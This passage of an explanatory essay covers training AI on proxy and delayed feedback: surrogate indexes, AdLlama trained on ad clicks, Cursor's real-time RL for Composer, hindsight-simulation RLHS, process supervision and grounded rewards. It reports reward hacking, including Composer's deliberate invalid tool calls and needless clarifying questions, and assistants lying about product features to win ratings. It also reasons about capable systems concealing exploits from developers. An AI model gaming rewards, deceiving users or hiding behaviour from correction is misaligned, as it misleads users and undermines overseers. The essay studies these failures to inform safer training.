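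Replacing sales with gross profit fixes this mistake. The owner's gross profit in the first week is 300 × $4, or $1,200, and four times that is $4,800. But regular customers may stock up when they see the lower price. If she sells 400 items in the first week and 300 a week afterwards, the new index predicts $6,400 and again favors the cut. Measuring for a month would reveal the stocking up, but not a competitor's response in the fourth month.

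The index can also mislead when the early measurements do carry the whole effect. Suppose shops with 50 more first-week sales used to earn $1,200 more a month, but $800 of the difference came from their busier streets. Advice that adds 50 first-week sales on a quiet street then adds only $400 a month, while the index predicts $1,200. Surrogacy fails because, among shops with equal early sales, those that needed the advice to reach that level tend to be on quieter streets, where they earn less later. Recording how busy each street is would solve this problem, but the records may omit other causes that affect both early sales and later earnings.

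*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which covers industry practice, distinguishes indexes based on ordinary records from those based on past experiments. With the second kind, a developer compares each past treatment's effect on the early measurements with its effect on the late result. Both effects come from randomized comparisons, so busy streets no longer distort them. The drawback is that a six-month trial supplies only one data point.

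Companies mostly use these indexes to choose between a few versions of a product. A model in training can instead try thousands of recommendations, and it will settle on whatever raises the early measurements most, such as deep discounts or a sale that ends on the day of the measurement. Similarly, the daily onion score in SMB Bench rose during training while profit fell. A developer could guard against this by following a random sample of shops for the full six months and re-estimating the index from them, which would also show when the early measurements had stopped predicting the later result.

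### Training on what users do next

A company with millions of users can record what they do within minutes of seeing an output. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Meta tool that suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. The earlier version imitated sample ads. The team trained its successor, AdLlama, on clicks.

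Advertisers had often written several texts for the same ad, keeping the image and target audience unchanged. The team paired these texts and labeled the one with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, as the winner. It used about 7 million pairs to train a Bradley-Terry reward model like those built from contractors' choices. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against this reward model, with a penalty for long texts.

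The reward model picked the winner in only about 57 percent of new pairs, probably in part because the labels were noisy. Texts could qualify with as few as 2,000 views. With that many views, two texts with true click rates of 3.0 and 3.2 percent would get about 60 and 64 clicks, each with a random error of about 8, so the worse text would win about a third of the time. Meta's software is also designed to find the text that does best with audiences, so the two texts in a pair may not have reached similar people.

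Even so, AdLlama did better than an imitation model in a randomized test with 34,849 US advertisers over ten weeks in 2024. The click-through rate was about 3.3 percent with AdLlama and 3.1 percent with the imitation model, a relative gain of 6.7 percent (95 percent interval about 0.7 to 13 percent). Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more ad variations. A weak reward model can evidently be useful when it is trained on millions of pairs, because even a slight regularity helps identify which features of a text attract clicks.

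But advertisers want sales, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for them. They used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal. If one click in 50 leads to a purchase, 2,000 views produce about 40 clicks and one sale. The team describes the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but the test did not measure purchases. Ad text that exaggerates a discount might attract more clicks from people who leave once they see the price.

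AdLlama's training also showed signs of reward hacking. After a certain point, the reward kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The team chose a version from before that point, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small set of human preferences. People's impressions of the text therefore helped limit the damage from training on clicks.

### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

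Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, uses live behavior much more quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer. Cursor releases a version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on a set of tests and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so the data come from the current model or one very close to it. This largely avoids having to correct for old data.

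In a live comparison, training made Composer's edits 2.28 percent more likely to stay in users' code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent. Response times also fell by 10.3 percent, which may itself have pleased users. Cursor did not publish sample sizes or error ranges, so it's hard to tell how reliable these small changes are.

Cursor's Composer model found two ways to exploit the reward. The first involved tool calls, which the model has to make to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 30 percent chance of success. Trying the task earns −0.4 on average, while a discarded example earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting examples with invalid calls as failures.

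The second exploit looked more like good behavior. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking a clarifying question instead of editing. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but Composer had no incentive to stop asking them. The team noticed that Composer was editing less often and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done. They treat each exploit as a bug report. Their argument is persuasive for faults that users or developers notice soon. But months can pass before anyone discovers a security flaw in an edit, and by then training will have rewarded the edit many times.

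Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit. For the shop owner, the nearest equivalent is whether she changes her prices after reading the reply. That would be easy to record early, but following advice has an especially weak link to benefiting from it. The British trial of personal advice found that people who followed suggestions felt better even when the suggestions were about hobbies.

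### Foresight and hindsight ratings

A developer can show the rater a simulated result instead of waiting for the real one. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *RLHS* and call it reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

They begin with what a rating measures. A user who rates advice at once has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. In simplified form, for a user who has decided what to do,

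foresight value = Σ b(s) · U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) · U(s),

where s is a possible state of the world and U(s) is how well the decision turns out in that state. The user's own probability for s after the conversation is b(s). P(s) is the probability that a simulator gives to s without seeing what the assistant said.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of those on sale has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The assistant claims that one television has 8K, and the customer is 95 percent convinced and buys it. The purchase has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but a hindsight value of −1 if the simulator knows the facts. An honest reply leads to no purchase, which is worth 0 on both measures. The lie therefore scores higher than the honest reply on immediate ratings but lower on hindsight ratings.

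### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues built their main experiment around such purchases. Each conversation concerned three products of one type, such as televisions or laptops, each with a price and eight features. Only the assistant could see a table of the features. The table sometimes left a feature unspecified, which gave the assistant a chance to bluff. The customer had one absolute requirement and sometimes also wanted the lowest price.

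The utility of the customer's decision was

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product did not meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the dearer one earns 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

The large language model Llama 3.1 70B played the customer. It talked to the assistants of two stores, made its decisions, and said which store's service it preferred. Under immediate feedback, it gave its preference right after deciding. Under partial hindsight, it was first told whether the product it had bought met the requirement. Under oracle hindsight, it was first given the full information. For each consulting task, the team collected 10,000 training comparisons and used them to train small open models.

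The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains against a reward model. DPO trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Method | When the customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a partial simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
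| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a partial simulated result | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training with immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered utility. The average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of customers bought something that failed their one requirement. Training with simulated results raised both satisfaction and utility. The final utility of 0.18 is still modest, though customers can't score above 0 when no product suits them.

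The same pattern appeared when the assistants recommended restaurants and online courses. Training on the shopping task also affected how Llama 3 8B performed on a group of tests for made-up content. Its average accuracy was 44 percent before training, 43 percent after training on immediate feedback and 50 percent after training on hindsight feedback.

### What human customers thought

All the training feedback came from a language model, so Liang and colleagues tested two of the trained assistants with 200 people. Each person received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

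| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received almost the same immediate ratings, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either one. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, these ratings did not correlate significantly with utility. Once people knew the result, their ratings of that assistant fell by more than a point, while ratings of the other hardly changed.

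The study used only ten shopping scenarios with prewritten replies, so it covers a narrow range of conversations. The hindsight-trained assistant did consistently better across them, which makes a fluke unlikely. But the participants had nothing at stake, and the task took about five minutes. Their disappointment with an imaginary television purchase may be a poor guide to how the shop owner would judge advice after six months of lower profits, when she has also had to explain the result to herself.

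The team also checked whether the simulated customer resembled real ones. In ten comparisons between stores, its preference matched the majority of 30 people every time. This is encouraging but rests on few cases. A simulated customer that matched the majority only three-quarters of the time would still have about a 6 percent chance of matching it in all ten.

### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight feedback works even with an inaccurate simulator. The simulator doesn't take the conversation as input, so the assistant can't directly improve the simulated result through what it says and has no incentive to mislead the user for that purpose.

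In the television example, training discourages lying only if the simulator is wrong less than half the time. Suppose that, when a television lacks 8K resolution, the simulator wrongly gives it 8K with probability e. A lie that leads to a purchase then earns e − (1 − e), or 2e − 1, on average, while honesty still earns 0. If the simulator is wrong 20 percent of the time, lying earns −0.6 and training discourages it. If it is wrong 60 percent of the time about a particular brand, lying about that brand earns 0.2 and training encourages it.

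Hindsight feedback therefore removes the reward for changing the rater's expectations, but not the reward for steering users towards whatever the simulator overrates. The simulator's random errors average out over many conversations, but a consistent error trains the assistant to give the same bad advice, which users may follow only if the assistant misleads them.

When the team replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model, utility after PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. But the experiment was a fairly easy test of the claim, because the simulator only had to predict whether a product had a certain feature, and the task's table usually contained the answer. To simulate the price cut, a model would have to predict how many people will buy at $18. If the assistant's model wrongly predicts that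 price cuts usually pay, and it also simulates the result, the simulation will confirm the assistant's advice.

A simulation can also stop too early. Liang and colleagues count a result r in period t as γᵗ · r, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later results matter less. If the simulation ends after period N, the estimated difference in value between two assistants can be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

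With monthly results between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.9, the largest possible difference is 10. The bound on the error is 8.1 for N = 1 and 0.7 for N = 24. This bound covers only the error from the part of the future that the simulation leaves out, and it holds only if the simulated part is accurate. A simulation that ended after the shop's busy first week would still make the price cut look better.

Seeing the result also doesn't show the rater what else could have happened. In one of the team's examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. An assistant trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model qualified, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the customer had no reason to complain, although the decision's utility was only 0.81. Oracle hindsight would have revealed the cheaper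 option. For the shop, oracle hindsight would require a reliable simulation of profits at both $18 and $20, and the owner could use that simulation to answer the question without the assistant.

### Grading the reasoning

Process supervision rewards the steps that lead to an answer, so it doesn't need the final result, which is all that outcome supervision rewards. In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, then at the research organization Ought, argued for building AI systems around steps that people can understand and check. One reason is that many important tasks, such as long-range forecasts and policy decisions, give no usable result in time. They also argued that a powerful system trained on a measured outcome may learn to game the measurement, while a system trained on its steps has less opportunity to do so.

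The price advice shows why this is appealing. A sound process would be to find out what the goods cost, work out the new margin, calculate that the owner needs 1,500 sales, and ask whether a 10 percent cut is likely to raise sales by half. A judge could have checked the advice for these steps in a few minutes and caught the missing calculation. The grade also wouldn't depend on luck. Rentschler and Roberts found some support for the idea in grade-school maths, where a model rewarded for logical reasoning ignored a wrong answer planted in its prompt.

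However, some steps are easier to check than others. A judge can check the margin and the break-even figure with arithmetic, but the claim that shoppers in this neighborhood compare prices closely, and that sales will therefore rise by half, is a forecast. A judge who can't test that forecast has to grade it on whether it sounds right, so the grade for the most important step is a plausibility signal.

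If judges catch, say, 80 percent of false steps, a model that tries many versions of an argument during training will gradually learn which errors the judges miss, just as models trained on approval learned to write more convincing wrong answers. Splitting an argument into steps makes errors easier to find but does not give the judge any new knowledge. It could even create false confidence if each step seems reasonable and nobody notices that an important one is missing.

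### Rewards from consequences

Process supervision also penalizes good ideas that the judge doesn't understand. For this reason, Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want AI systems to learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. They argue that having people judge actions before seeing the results limits performance, because a system can't discover a strategy that its raters underestimate. Expert raters in the early stages of a scientific field, for example, would have rewarded reasoning that fitted the mistaken theories of their time.

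Silver and Sutton call rewards that come from the environment "grounded". A health assistant's reward might depend on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's on exam results. A single fixed measure would suit few users, so they sketch a reward function that combines different measurements depending on the user's goal, such as getting fitter or learning Spanish.

Learning then happens at two levels. The assistant tries to raise the current mixture, while the user's feedback adjusts the mixture itself. In the simplest version, with measurements g₁ to g_k, the reward is

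R = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_k g_k,

and the user's satisfaction changes the weights w. If the shop owner's profits rise but she has to work every evening, she can complain, and the reward function can give more weight to her hours. A small amount of human feedback could in this way direct a large amount of learning from measurements.

A system can raise these measurements in ways nobody wanted. If the assistant runs the shop and its reward is monthly profit, it could buy cheaper goods of worse quality, pay suppliers late or put off repairs. Penalizing customer complaints gives it a reason to make complaining difficult, and rewarding the owner's satisfaction gives it a reason to tell her that all is well. Adjusting the weights can't solve the problem if every available mixture allows a high score through harmful behavior. The adjustment also relies on user ratings, which have the weaknesses that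 immediate feedback showed in the shopping experiment.

Silver and Sutton reply in part that people can correct a bad reward function by trial and error, much as an employer changes a target when staff start gaming it. They concede that this doesn't guarantee good behavior and that people have fewer chances to intervene when systems act alone for long periods. Cursor's experience supports their argument, since the company found both exploits and changed the reward. But it could observe Composer's behavior within hours, and neither exploit involved concealment.

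Correction becomes less dependable as systems get better at planning. A system that pursues a high score and can foresee that its developers will change the reward has a reason to hide what it is doing, or to act before they can stop it. Developers may then fix every exploit they find while the ones they can't detect remain. Even without concealment, delay makes correction less dependable, because a shop could lose its reputation long before its owner could find the cause in six months of accounts.

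A developer could combine the two approaches by rewarding results while requiring a person to approve each major plan before the system carries it out. The owner would reject a plan to buy spoiled stock however profitable it looked. She would probably also reject some unusual plans that would have worked, so her judgment would again partly limit what the system could achieve, which learning from results was supposed to prevent.
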